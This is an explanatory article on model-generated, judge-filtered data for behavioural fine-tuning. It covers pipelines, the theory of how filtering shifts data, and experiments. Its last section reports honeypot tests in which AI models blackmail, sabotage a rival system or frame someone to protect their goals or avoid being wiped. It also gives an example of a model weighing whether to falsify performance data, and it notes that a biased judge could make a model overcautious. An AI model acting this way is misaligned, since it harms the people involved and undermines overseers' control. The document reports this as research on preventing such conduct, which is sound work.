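# Model-generated, judge-filtered data for behavioural fine-tuning: effects, realism and reporting

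## How generated and judge-filtered training data is made

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of this later training adds knowledge or skill, such as in mathematics or programming. Behavioural fine-tuning is the part meant to change how the model acts, such as how honest, cautious, warm or blunt it is. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on eleven personas, including a sarcastic one and a loving one. When asked where to buy steroids, the original model and all the retrained versions shown in the paper declined to help, but each retrained version did so in its own manner.

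Behavioural fine-tuning usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, … (words or pieces of words), SFT adjusts the model to raise the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The calculation is the same whether a person or, as is now very often the case, another language model wrote the response.

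The generator is the model that writes the prompts, the responses or both. A judge, also a language model, scores each example against written criteria, called the rubric, and the score determines whether the example stays in the dataset. The student is the model trained on the remaining examples. One model can fill several of these roles. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents to give their helper agents only the tools and files they need, the same model served as generator and, in a separate call, as judge.

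### One dataset from start to finish

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer notices that its assistant makes up dates, prices and citations when it does not know them, and wants it to admit uncertainty instead. The developer first writes down the target behaviour. The assistant should name the part of a question it cannot answer, answer the rest, and suggest where the user could look. It should also answer plainly when it does know. Without that last requirement, the dataset might contain only unanswerable questions, and the student model could learn to hedge about everything.

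The next step is to make the prompts varied. A generator asked for two thousand prompts at once tends to repeat itself, so the developer has it list forty topics, then ten situations for each topic, then five prompts for each situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure used at Anthropic, called a fan-out. For one collection, the company's model, Claude, listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each subtype.

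One of the resulting prompts comes from an imaginary user who has inherited a sewing machine, gives its serial number, and asks when it was made and what it would sell for. A model can also work from existing prompts or problems. Maiya's group wrote several prompts by hand for each line of a persona's description and had a model extend the list. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) started from existing mathematics problems and had a model either remove necessary information or make the problem extremely hard. A separate model then checked whether each rewritten problem had the intended kind of difficulty.

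The generator answers every prompt four times, giving 8,000 responses. One response about the sewing machine states flatly that it dates from 1957. Another explains that makers' records can often date a machine from its serial number, says it cannot match this one, and describes what affects the price. A third declines to discuss the matter.

The judge checks whether each response meets the rubric by not inventing facts, identifying what is unknown, and still helping with the rest. The flat answer fails because it invents a fact, and the refusal fails because it is unhelpful. If 3,200 of the 8,000 responses pass, the acceptance rate is 40%. The rate could be 60% for software questions and only 15% for medical ones, which would make medicine a much smaller share of the finished dataset than of the prompts.

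In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the generator produced 4,413 records of agents at work, and 2,871 of them (65%) met every criterion. The judge found an incorrect or incomplete result in 895 records, a failure to use the required skill in 431, unnatural behaviour in 385 and improper access to protected files in 129; some records had more than one of these faults. A different judge model reached the same overall verdict on 91 of 100 randomly sampled records. The choice between those two judges therefore made little difference, though both could still disagree with a careful human reader.

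Ordinary software then cleans the surviving examples without a judge. It drops near-copies and can also catch mechanical faults. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes filters for malformed examples and repetitive reasoning. NVIDIA also searched for phrases such as "our nation" after audits found that some of its generators occasionally produced nationalistic narratives.

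Finally, the developer trains the student and tests it. The test should be a held-out evaluation, one that differs from the training examples and played no part in building them. Holding back a few hundred of the 2,000 prompts gives only a weak test, because those prompts share the generator's topics and phrasing. Real users' questions on topics outside the original forty would be a harder test. Questions that the assistant can answer would also be harder, because they would reveal whether the student had merely learned to sound unsure.

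### Threshold, best of several, rewriting

The hypothetical developer kept every response above a fixed score. *FineInstructions* (2026) also used a fixed threshold, keeping each pair of instruction and answer that a small judge model rated at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A hard prompt can drop out of the dataset because none of its responses meets the threshold.

A developer can instead sample several responses to each prompt and keep only the best. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA built chat data this way for a larger model, using one model to write the candidates and a scoring model to choose among them. This method keeps a response to every prompt, even when all the candidates are poor.

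In rewriting, a model revises the weak response instead of discarding it. In the sewing-machine case, a rewriter could add the missing advice about makers' records to the blanket refusal. Kutasov's group showed a fresh instance of Claude the prompt, the first response and the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. They asked it to bring the response closer to that text. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) made a much lighter edit in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled answers from the model they meant to train and added hedges to reflect how much its answers varied between attempts.

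Selecting responses, whether by keeping those that meet a score threshold or by taking the best of several, can only change the proportions of responses that the generator already produces. Rewriting can add content that no sample contained, but it may also add the rewriter's own tendencies. Many pipelines use both.

### Instructions that disappear before training

A generator often gives better responses when the developer describes what a good one looks like. The developer can put that guidance in the system prompt (text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message), sample a response, and delete the guidance before training. In the uncertainty case, the system prompt would contain two paragraphs on separating the known from the unknown, and the student would train on only the question about the sewing machine and the response.

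Context distillation is older than most judge-filtered pipelines. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) described it as follows. With instructions C in its context, a model gives a text X the probability p(X | C). Training moves the model's probability without the instructions, p(X), towards p(X | C), so that the instructions no longer take up space in every conversation. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and student start as the same model, and the student learns only from the difference between their inputs.

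OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied this to safety rules. OpenAI put the relevant rules in the system prompt, sampled reasoning and answers that referred to them, filtered the results with a scoring model that could also read the rules, and removed the system prompts before SFT. Because the sampled reasoning discusses the rules, the student learns their content from the reasoning alone. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, by contrast, the judge never saw the written step-by-step procedure that the generator followed. Seeing the deleted text lets a judge check whether a response obeys it, but a judge that hasn't seen it is closer to the student's position and is probably better placed to notice a response that makes sense only to someone who has.

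### Conversations and documents

Most behavioural training data consists of chat transcripts, from which the student learns to produce the assistant's side. Developers also generate documents that resemble pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and short stories. Kutasov's group calls training on these documents "synthetic document fine-tuning" and uses "SFT" only for training on chat transcripts. For the uncertainty project, a document might be an essay on why a good assistant admits ignorance, or a story about a library's AI system that admits ignorance under pressure.

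Training data can demonstrate a behaviour in transcripts or describe it in documents. Kutasov's group suspects that models absorb new information more readily from documents because they learned from documents in pretraining. A transcript in which the assistant recites unfamiliar facts could instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The group offers this explanation as a belief and says that it does not fully understand the difference.

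Documents have their own plausibility problems. Anthropic instructed the generator not to include dates, links or experts with credentials, since these would plainly be fabricated. It also banned a list of overused names, including Chen and Johnson.

### Two questions about realism

Generated examples have a realism gap if they differ from the situations or responses they represent in any way that could change what the student learns. The prompts may be unlike those the student will actually receive, or the responses may be unlike those it would produce itself.

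The guidance that Kutasov's group gave Claude for revising prompts points to several faults in the generated user messages. The users opened with "Hi there" or introduced themselves by name, wrote long, tidy messages, and gave more background than a person normally would. A student model trained on such prompts might learn to express uncertainty in reply to messages like these but still answer with unwarranted confidence when someone types nine words with no punctuation.

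The second question is usually described with the terms on-policy and off-policy, which writers define more or less strictly. For a stored dataset, on-policy data means responses sampled from the student as it would ordinarily produce them. Off-policy data means responses from another model, a person, or the student under special instructions. Responses written under guidance that the developer later deletes are therefore off-policy even when the student wrote them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which learning is on-policy only if the responses come from the model in its current state, and treats SFT as a standard off-policy method. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) similarly counts a fixed dataset as off-policy even if the student wrote all of it, because the student changes during training.

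When the target behaviour is admitting uncertainty, it matters which model writes the responses. A generator that has more knowledge than the student will confidently answer questions the student cannot. Each answer may be true and well written, so a judge would have good reason to pass it. But training on these answers may teach the student to sound confident about things outside its knowledge. Eikema's group starts from the student's own samples, which ties the hedges to the student's knowledge.

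### Why developers generate data

Human data for this stage of training is scarce, which *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) attributes to privacy constraints, the need for expert knowledge and the cost of annotation. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a textbook chapter, reports that model-made preference labels (verdicts on which of two responses is better) can approximate human ones at a fraction of the price. It also warns that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent but more biased, so the model's errors tend to point the same way. Rejected responses also use computing time, so *Know When To Fold 'Em* proposes checking problems and half-finished solutions and abandoning the bad ones early.

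Privacy matters most where the useful conversations are the most sensitive. The uncertainty project would benefit greatly from real medical questions, but those could expose patients' private information, and questions about invented patients avoid that risk.

Some situations are also probably too rare in ordinary chat logs to collect. Kutasov's group wanted Claude to behave well when it had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They had Claude write tens of thousands of such honeypots, invented scenarios that offer a model a chance to misbehave.

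Generating data also lets the developer control its content. For the safety data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA matched each prompt to a policy and generated the response under that policy. It then translated the English set into six languages, discarded translations that differed too much from the original, and balanced the remaining data to about 45,000 examples in English and 15,000 in each of the other languages.

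### Early history and present use

In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started from 175 tasks written by people and had the language model GPT-3 propose more. Each prompt contained eight example instructions, six written by people and two by the model. The group filtered the results with simple rules rather than a judge model. For example, a new instruction joined the pool only if its wording did not overlap too closely with any instruction already there. The process yielded about 52,000 instructions, which the group used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself. An expert checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every part.

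Also in 2022, researchers at Anthropic used language models to write test questions about model behaviour, an approach known as model-written evaluations. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, brought rewriting and model judgement into training. A model answered prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, criticised each answer according to a written principle, and revised it. The group then ran SFT on the revisions. A model then chose the less harmful of two responses, and those choices guided a further stage of reinforcement learning. Models had written about 77% of the 182,831 harmful prompts.

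By 2026 the practice is routine at several large developers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes model-written responses for chat, safety, science, search and programming, with a judge model filtering the science data. NVIDIA's smaller Nano model was trained on more than 18 million SFT examples. According to Manning's chapter, the outputs of stronger models have largely replaced human-written responses for teaching models to follow instructions, while people still supply ground truth and work on the hardest problems. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Academic work on behaviour started later. Maiya's group called shaping an assistant's character a critical part of industry training that researchers outside the companies had barely studied.

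## What filtering does to the distribution of examples, in theory

A short formula from elementary probability gives the amount by which a judge's selection changes the proportions of responses in a dataset, and most of the theory in this area builds on it.

Suppose that the generator writes response y to prompt x with probability p(y | x), and that the judge accepts this response with probability a(x, y). If the judge always returns the same verdict on the same text, a(x, y) is either 0 or 1. If its verdicts vary from call to call, a(x, y) lies somewhere between. The chance that the generator writes y and the judge then accepts it is p(y | x) × a(x, y). Adding up these products over every possible response gives the acceptance rate for the prompt, A(x). The kept responses to that prompt therefore follow the distribution

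k(y | x) = p(y | x) a(x, y) / A(x).

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) uses the same formula for the data-collection step of ReST-EM, a Google DeepMind method in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct solutions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare et al., 2025) shows that SFT on the kept examples, whether written by the student or another model, moves the student towards k(y | x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, training would end with the student writing each response as often as it occurs among the kept examples.

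### A filter cannot supply what the generator never writes

If the generator never writes a certain kind of response, p(y | x) is zero and so is k(y | x), however good the judge is. For responses it does write, filtering can multiply the share of any kind by at most 1/A(x), because no acceptance probability exceeds 1. The invented uncertainty dataset had an acceptance rate of 40%, so the maximum increase is 2.5 times. If one in a thousand generated responses asked the user a useful question before answering, at most one in four hundred of the kept responses would do so. A stricter judge raises this maximum but discards more responses.

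Taking the best of n samples has a similar cap. A response cannot win more often than it appears among the candidates, so its share grows by a factor of at most n. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the shift across all responses by averaging log(k/p) over the kept ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound for best-of-n of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100, so an extra sample adds less when n is already large. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true shift can be far smaller than the bound. With two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound keeps growing with n.

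In practice it is hard to tell whether a model never produces a good answer or only rarely does. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *DART-Math* that a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters solved about 90% of a set of competition problems at least once when given about a hundred attempts at each. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. When it gave a single answer, that answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated fifty candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it ranked highest was that close for only 19.2%, so finding the good answers required an outside check.

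### What the rubric leaves out

For two responses to the same prompt, the formula gives

k(y₁ | x) / k(y₂ | x) = [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] × [a(x, y₁) / a(x, y₂)].

When the judge is equally likely to accept both, the last factor is 1 and their proportions stay as the generator left them.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit uncertainty and explain why it is uncertain, but the rubric covers only the admission. The generator writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are good and give reasons, 700 are good but give no reasons, and 200 are bad. The judge keeps 98% of the good responses, with or without reasons, and 5% of the bad ones.

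| Kind of response | Written | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with reasons | 100 | 98 | 10% | 12.3% |
| Good, without reasons | 700 | 686 | 70% | 86.4% |
| Bad | 200 | 10 | 20% | 1.3% |

The filter has removed almost all the bad responses, but the share of responses with reasons has risen only from 10% to about 12%, entirely because there are fewer bad responses. A flawless judge would raise it only to 12.5%, since 100 of the 800 good responses give reasons.

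The developer could add a criterion to the rubric that responses should give reasons. If the judge then kept only 20% of the good responses without reasons, 248 responses would remain, less than a third of the original dataset, and 40% of them would give reasons. Adding reasons to the 700 good responses that lack them would avoid that loss.

A filter selects for whatever affects the judge's verdict, which may differ from what the rubric names. If a judge tends to pass longer answers, the kept answers will be longer even if no criterion mentions length. A filter can also miss a property that matters. Filters for mathematics data usually compare only the final answer with the known one, so they pass solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. When Singh's group showed the model the correct answer in advance, to get more solutions to difficult problems, the number of these false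 successes rose substantially.

### Hard prompts thin out

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. If a prompt x makes up a share d(x) of the original set and has acceptance rate A(x), and each prompt gets the same number of attempts, its share of the kept examples is d(x) A(x) divided by the overall acceptance rate.

If a judge filters one response to each of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard prompts, accepting 95% of the responses to easy prompts and 30% of those to hard prompts, 950 easy and 300 hard examples remain. The share of hard prompts falls from 50% to 24%. In behavioural fine-tuning, a prompt is usually hard because the generator often responds to it with the fault that the developer wants to remove, so filtering tends to reduce the share of examples covering the situations for which the developer built the dataset.

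Tong's group measured the effect in MetaMathQA, a public dataset that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated from a collection of competition problems. In the original collection, the hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems. In the part of MetaMathQA the group examined, that level supplied only 10.5% of the responses, and 51.1% of its problems had no new response. Repeating the process makes the imbalance worse. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a model trains on its own filtered solutions over several rounds, solutions to difficult problems almost disappear.

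The simplest remedy is to cap the number of responses kept for each prompt. Singh's group sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept no more than ten. At the acceptance rates in the invented example, this cap would reduce the responses kept for an easy prompt from about thirty to ten, while a hard prompt would still have nine or ten. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 2% would still average less than one kept response.

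A quota goes further, because the developer keeps sampling until each prompt has enough accepted responses. Tong's group made one dataset with a target of 40 correct solutions per problem and another whose target rose with difficulty, up to 192. They capped the number of attempts so that sampling would end. Students trained on these sets did better at mathematics than students trained on an ordinary filtered set of the same size. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a staged version with 2, then 10, then 100 attempts, so that harder problems get more attempts. Ding's group instead gives the model hints on difficult problems. This takes less computing time, but it changes p(y | x) itself, and the student later has to produce the response without the hint.

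A kept response takes 1/A(x) attempts on average, so a prompt with 1% acceptance needs about a hundred attempts for each one. A less visible problem with quotas is that the judge's mistakes make up more of the kept data when good responses are rare. Suppose again that the judge keeps 98% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If half of the generator's responses to a prompt are good, about 5% of the kept ones will be bad. If only one in twenty is good, 49% of the kept ones will be bad. More sampling fills the quota faster but doesn't reduce that percentage.

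Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programming, where automatic tests serve as the judge. They took solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them against a much fuller hidden set. The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. The wrong solutions were also worse in ways that neither set of tests measured, such as naming and commenting. Stroebl and colleagues extend the warning to training data that developers collect by resampling, and count language-model judges among the imperfect checkers. A developer who sets quotas therefore has good reason to inspect the accepted responses to hard prompts more closely than the rest.

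### Repeating the process

Many theorists study a loop in which a model generates data, a judge filters it, the model trains on what remains, and the new model generates the next batch. If each student matched its training data perfectly, the acceptance factor would apply again in every round. The example with reasons starts with four good responses for each bad one, and would have 78 after one round and about 1,500 after two. The proportion of good responses that give reasons would stay at one in eight however long the loop ran.

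Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out the case where the judge compares candidates. The model draws K candidates, and the judge picks candidate xᵢ with probability exp(r(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ)), where r is the reward, a number expressing how much the judge likes a candidate. Better candidates win more often, but not always. One round multiplies the probability of each output by a weight that is always below K. As K becomes very large, the update approaches

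pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)],

where E[exp(r)] is the average under the current model. After t rounds, the original probability has gained a factor proportional to exp(t · r(x)). An output that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7 in one round and about 150 in five.

Filtering is related to preference optimisation, which trains a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from its starting point. The solution is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), so t rounds of selection with large K give the same distribution as preference optimisation with β = 1/t. Each further round therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. The judge's choices have this effect even if nobody specifies a reward or a penalty.

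Ferbach et al. also prove that the variance of exp(r) shrinks to zero. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the current variance of exp(r), divided by the highest attainable value of exp(r). The average rises quickly while outputs differ in reward and stops rising once they all have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward that the original model could reach.

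In the limit, filtering keeps only the top-scoring outputs, in their original relative proportions. This removes variation in reward, but its effect on other kinds of variety depends on how finely the judge scores. Under a pass-or-fail rubric, every output that passes remains, and these may include many styles and opinions. With a score from 1 to 100, the top-scoring outputs may all be written in one narrow way.

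The group illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In every round, an image model produced 50,000 images and selection kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it ranked most likely. This reward favours no class by design, but the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

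Adding real images to each round kept the classes roughly equal while the reward still rose. The corresponding theorem bounds the model's distance from the reference data when λ, the ratio of selected to reference examples, is below 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of candidates the judge chooses among. This means selected examples must make up less than 1/K of each batch, or under a quarter when K is 4. Most behavioural datasets that come entirely from a generator are far from meeting this condition.

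### Convergence to what the judge believes

Ferbach's model does not define truth separately from the reward. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) do so in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, which lets them study what happens when the judge is mistaken. They use linear regression, where the task is to estimate a set of coefficients θ* from noisy data. The judge uses its own version of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to the value θ_c predicts. The regression model then refits to the accepted points and generates more.

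In one round, the filter discards points far from the judge's expectation, which reduces the random error left over from a small original dataset. It also pulls the estimate towards θ_c. If the judge is nearly right and many points are accepted, the reduction in random error outweighs this pull and the model improves.

Apart from sampling noise, the expected squared distance between the model and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, and it goes to zero if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The influence of the original data fades over many rounds. A stricter judge changes how quickly the model converges, but the model still converges to θ_c. Unless θ_c equals θ*, the early gains level off and may reverse.

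Simulations matched this. With a biased judge, the estimates settled over sixty rounds at the judge's coefficients rather than the true ones. The group then trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. The judge was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. They kept the best 10% of images for each digit, so that the digits easiest to generate did not take over. After forty rounds, the best model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker judges, quality plateaued early or declined.

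A third experiment used a small language model that summarised news articles. Over fifteen rounds, filtered training improved the summaries until the gains levelled off, while unfiltered training made no real difference. The experiment supports the early gains and the plateau. But the filter ranked summaries by their overlap with human-written reference summaries, so the experiment doesn't test how a mistaken judge affects text.

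For behaviour, θ_c naturally corresponds to how the judge interprets the rubric, and θ* to what the developer meant. Suppose the rubric asks for "appropriate caution" and the judge's standard is slightly too cautious. The first round might well improve the assistant by removing reckless answers. According to the theory, continuing the loop would make the assistant as overcautious as the judge. Yi's group acknowledges that the analogy is loose, because there may be no single true model of natural language to converge on.

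### How accurate the judge must be

Feng's group gives a threshold for this in a simple classification problem. The generator labels each example and is wrong with probability e. The judge keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. In the limit of infinite data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if e is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if e is above it.

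The selection formula implies that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the kept examples when (1 − e)φ is greater than eψ, or equivalently when e is below the threshold p*. With no filter, φ and ψ are equal and the generator must be right more than half the time. With the judge from the earlier example, φ = 0.98 and ψ = 0.05, so p* is about 0.95, and most of the kept labels would be correct even if the generator were wrong nine times in ten.

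That conclusion is much too optimistic for behavioural data. The theorem assumes two possible labels, a linear classifier, data of a particular well-behaved kind, and a judge whose verdicts on different examples are independent. Such a classifier gives one answer per input, so it can learn the right answer even if only a modest majority of the labels are correct. SFT, however, trains a language model to reproduce the proportions of different responses in its data. If 30% of the kept responses to questions about prices invent a figure, a student that learned its data perfectly would invent a figure in 30% of its answers to those questions.

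The ratio ψ/φ is still worth measuring because it determines how far a filter reduces the share of bad examples. It depends on the generator as well as the judge. In a news-summarisation test, Feng's group generated summaries with the language model Llama-2 and compared several ways of selecting among them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting with it worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better, and the measured values of p* agreed with that order.

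The group attributes part of Llama-2's success to the choice of articles. In the eigenvalue task, the model chose among answers to one fixed problem, and its own preferences did not help. In the summarisation task, it chose among pairs of article and summary, which also changed the mix of articles. A shift in the mix of prompts does harm when it removes hard cases, but it can also produce a gain.

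### Alternating between conflicting preferences

If one fixed preference leads a loop to collapse, two conflicting ones might prevent it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, keep Ferbach's model of selection but choose the reward at random each time, using r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q. For large K the update becomes

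pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) [q exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x))/Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂).

They prove that under certain conditions the model's outputs end up divided between two groups, one near the best for each reward. The two groups must not overlap, the original model must already produce both, and the share of outputs outside them must shrink at every round. Each reward must also give low scores to the outputs that score best on the other. If it gives them some credit, which the paper calls leakage, the first group's final share can differ from q. With leakage factors κ₁ and κ₂, that share lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂). For q = 0.5 and both factors equal to 0.1, the range is 44% to 56%. With no leakage the share is exactly q, which is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise between two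 parties with different influence.

The group repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards for different image classes and measured the spread of the output over classes by its entropy, which is 0 for a single class and 2.3 for ten equal ones. One reward gave 0.03, two equally frequent rewards gave 1.10, and five gave 1.69. Unequal mixing preserved much less diversity than the simple theory suggests. A 30/70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, but the run with q = 0.3 ended at 0.04, an almost complete collapse to one class, so a minority preference with a 30% share did not reliably survive. Finite candidate pools and imperfect retraining may be responsible.

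Even where the theorem holds, a developer may not want its result. Alternating between a rubric that rewards caution and one that rewards directness could produce an assistant that is very cautious in some conversations and very blunt in others, regardless of what the user asked. The theory does not include prompts, so it cannot represent an assistant that is cautious about medicines and direct about spelling. When the group moved the two preferences closer together in a simulation, the model settled on a compromise between them and lost the variety.

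### A single round with a different generator

Much behavioural fine-tuning looks unlike these loops, with a single round of filtering and a student that is not the generator.

The same selection formula applies when a different model generates the student's training data, but all its limits are relative to that generator. Filtering cannot add examples the generator never writes, although most of the examples it keeps may be ones the student has never written. Singh's group got better results from training a smaller model on a larger model's filtered solutions than on the smaller model's own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

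Ferbach's theorem guarantees that the selected data scores higher than the generator's raw output, but not that it scores higher than the student's own output. Suppose the student already explains its uncertainty in half of its answers. Training it on the dataset from the worked example, where 12% of responses do so, would pull that rate down towards 12%, even though the filter worked as intended. In ordinary preference optimisation, the penalty keeps the student near its own earlier behaviour. In a single filtered round, the formula uses the generator's behaviour as its reference point instead.

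The results on collapse depend on repeated rounds of filtering. After one round of choosing among K candidates, no output is more than K times as common as before, and the outputs usually still vary plenty in reward. Yi's convergence to the judge's belief also takes many rounds, and even their one-round result concerns a model refitting its own estimate. The pull towards the judge plausibly still applies, since a single round already produces it. With two alternating rubrics, one round gives a weighted mixture of the two filtered datasets, with essentially no bargaining. Feng's threshold comes from a single round with a freshly trained student, so its structure fits best, but its two-label setting is the furthest from open-ended text.

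All of these theorems also leave out much of what happens in SFT. A student model starts with existing tendencies, is trained on a few thousand examples a few times, and is then used on prompts unlike any of them. Given the acceptance rates, the formula can predict the composition of a dataset quite precisely, but it predicts the behaviour of the trained model much less precisely.

A slow version of the loop can still occur across generations of models, if a developer uses the current model to write its successor's training data and filters that data with the same rubric and a similar judge. Fresh pretraining on human text and data from other sources would dilute the effect, much as real images did in Ferbach's experiment. The amount of dilution depends on the share of selected data and on how much the judge changed between generations. A developer needs a record of how each dataset was made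 to know either.

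## Experiments that compare filtering with rewriting

The fullest published comparison of filtered and rewritten training data is in *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 post by Kutasov and colleagues. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on a series of datasets. Those in which Claude had written the responses under special instructions or revised them afterwards worked far better than those in which a judge had only selected the responses.

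The work started from a failure reported the year before in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas where harmful conduct would serve the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to a shorter version of Kutasov and colleagues' post. The researchers had deliberately left the models no acceptable way to reach their goals, and the models preferred ethical routes when they had them. The percentages below therefore describe conduct when acceptable options are blocked and are little guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

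### Three tests and their look-alikes

Kutasov's group reports the average of three honeypot tests, which give the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model handles an organisation's email and has the goal of serving American interests. The messages reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published these scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them. Without further training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

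The group first trained against the tests, using generated honeypots with the same structure. In one, the assistant assesses damage to fishing boats, and a trial on Monday will determine whether a faster rival system takes over every repair in the region. The rival has a record of missing dangerous faults. In emails, staff suggest tampering with the rival through its diagnostic interface.

### Selecting responses by what the assistant did

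The simplest dataset contained about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. The model responded to scenarios very similar to the tests, designed to elicit misbehaviour, and a judge kept the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

A student that learned this data perfectly would never take the bait in such scenarios, so the theory of filtered datasets doesn't predict such a small change, though it does suggest a reason for it. If the model took the bait in the generated scenarios about as often as in the tests, then the judge kept 78% of the responses, so filtering could not make any kind of response more than about 1.3 times as common. Nearly all the training text would then be text that the model already tended to write.

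The judge's criterion also covered only the action. In the kept response about the fishing boats, the assistant dwells on the rival's failings and describes itself as torn before it rules out sabotage. A response that immediately rejected sabotage and explained why would also have passed, but the filter would not have favoured it.

The group also tried filtering by the score of a preference model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) that Anthropic was using in reinforcement learning. This worked less well than filtering with the judge. The group's explanation is that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these settings.

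### Sampling better responses before the filter

Next, the group kept the same scenarios and filter but had the model write its responses with a short statement of values in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. They tried seven statements. Six each covered one theme, such as honesty, deference to human decisions, or how to object to an unjust rule. The seventh combined most of these themes and worked best, reducing misbehaviour to about 3%.

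In one response written under the combined statement, the assistant considers altering performance data. It notes that this would falsify records, says the metric that will decide its future is inadequate, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The statement makes this kind of deliberation more common, and the filter then removes the few responses that still end badly.

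The amount of data does not explain the improvement. The sets contained about 30 million and 29 million tokens, and the results were similar when the group cut each set to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. Expanding the better set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

The shorter version of the post attributes the 3% result to "rewriting the responses". According to the technical version, the model sampled new responses under the added instructions and a judge then filtered them. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because sampling under instructions needs one model call per response, while revision needs at least two.

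An eighth statement, called "ruthless", has the opposite purpose and tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Putting it before well-behaved responses during training teaches the student to behave well despite the instruction, and the group reports that this lowers misbehaviour more.

### The "difficult advice" dataset

All of these datasets resemble the tests, so a low score could simply mean that the student had learned to recognise honeypots. The group therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant, which has no tools, only gives advice.

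The pipeline begins with a summary of the behaviour that worried the group, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. Claude reads this together with Anthropic's constitution and lists relevant principles. For each principle, it proposes several types of prompt and a scenario for each type. It then drafts the system prompt and the user's message.

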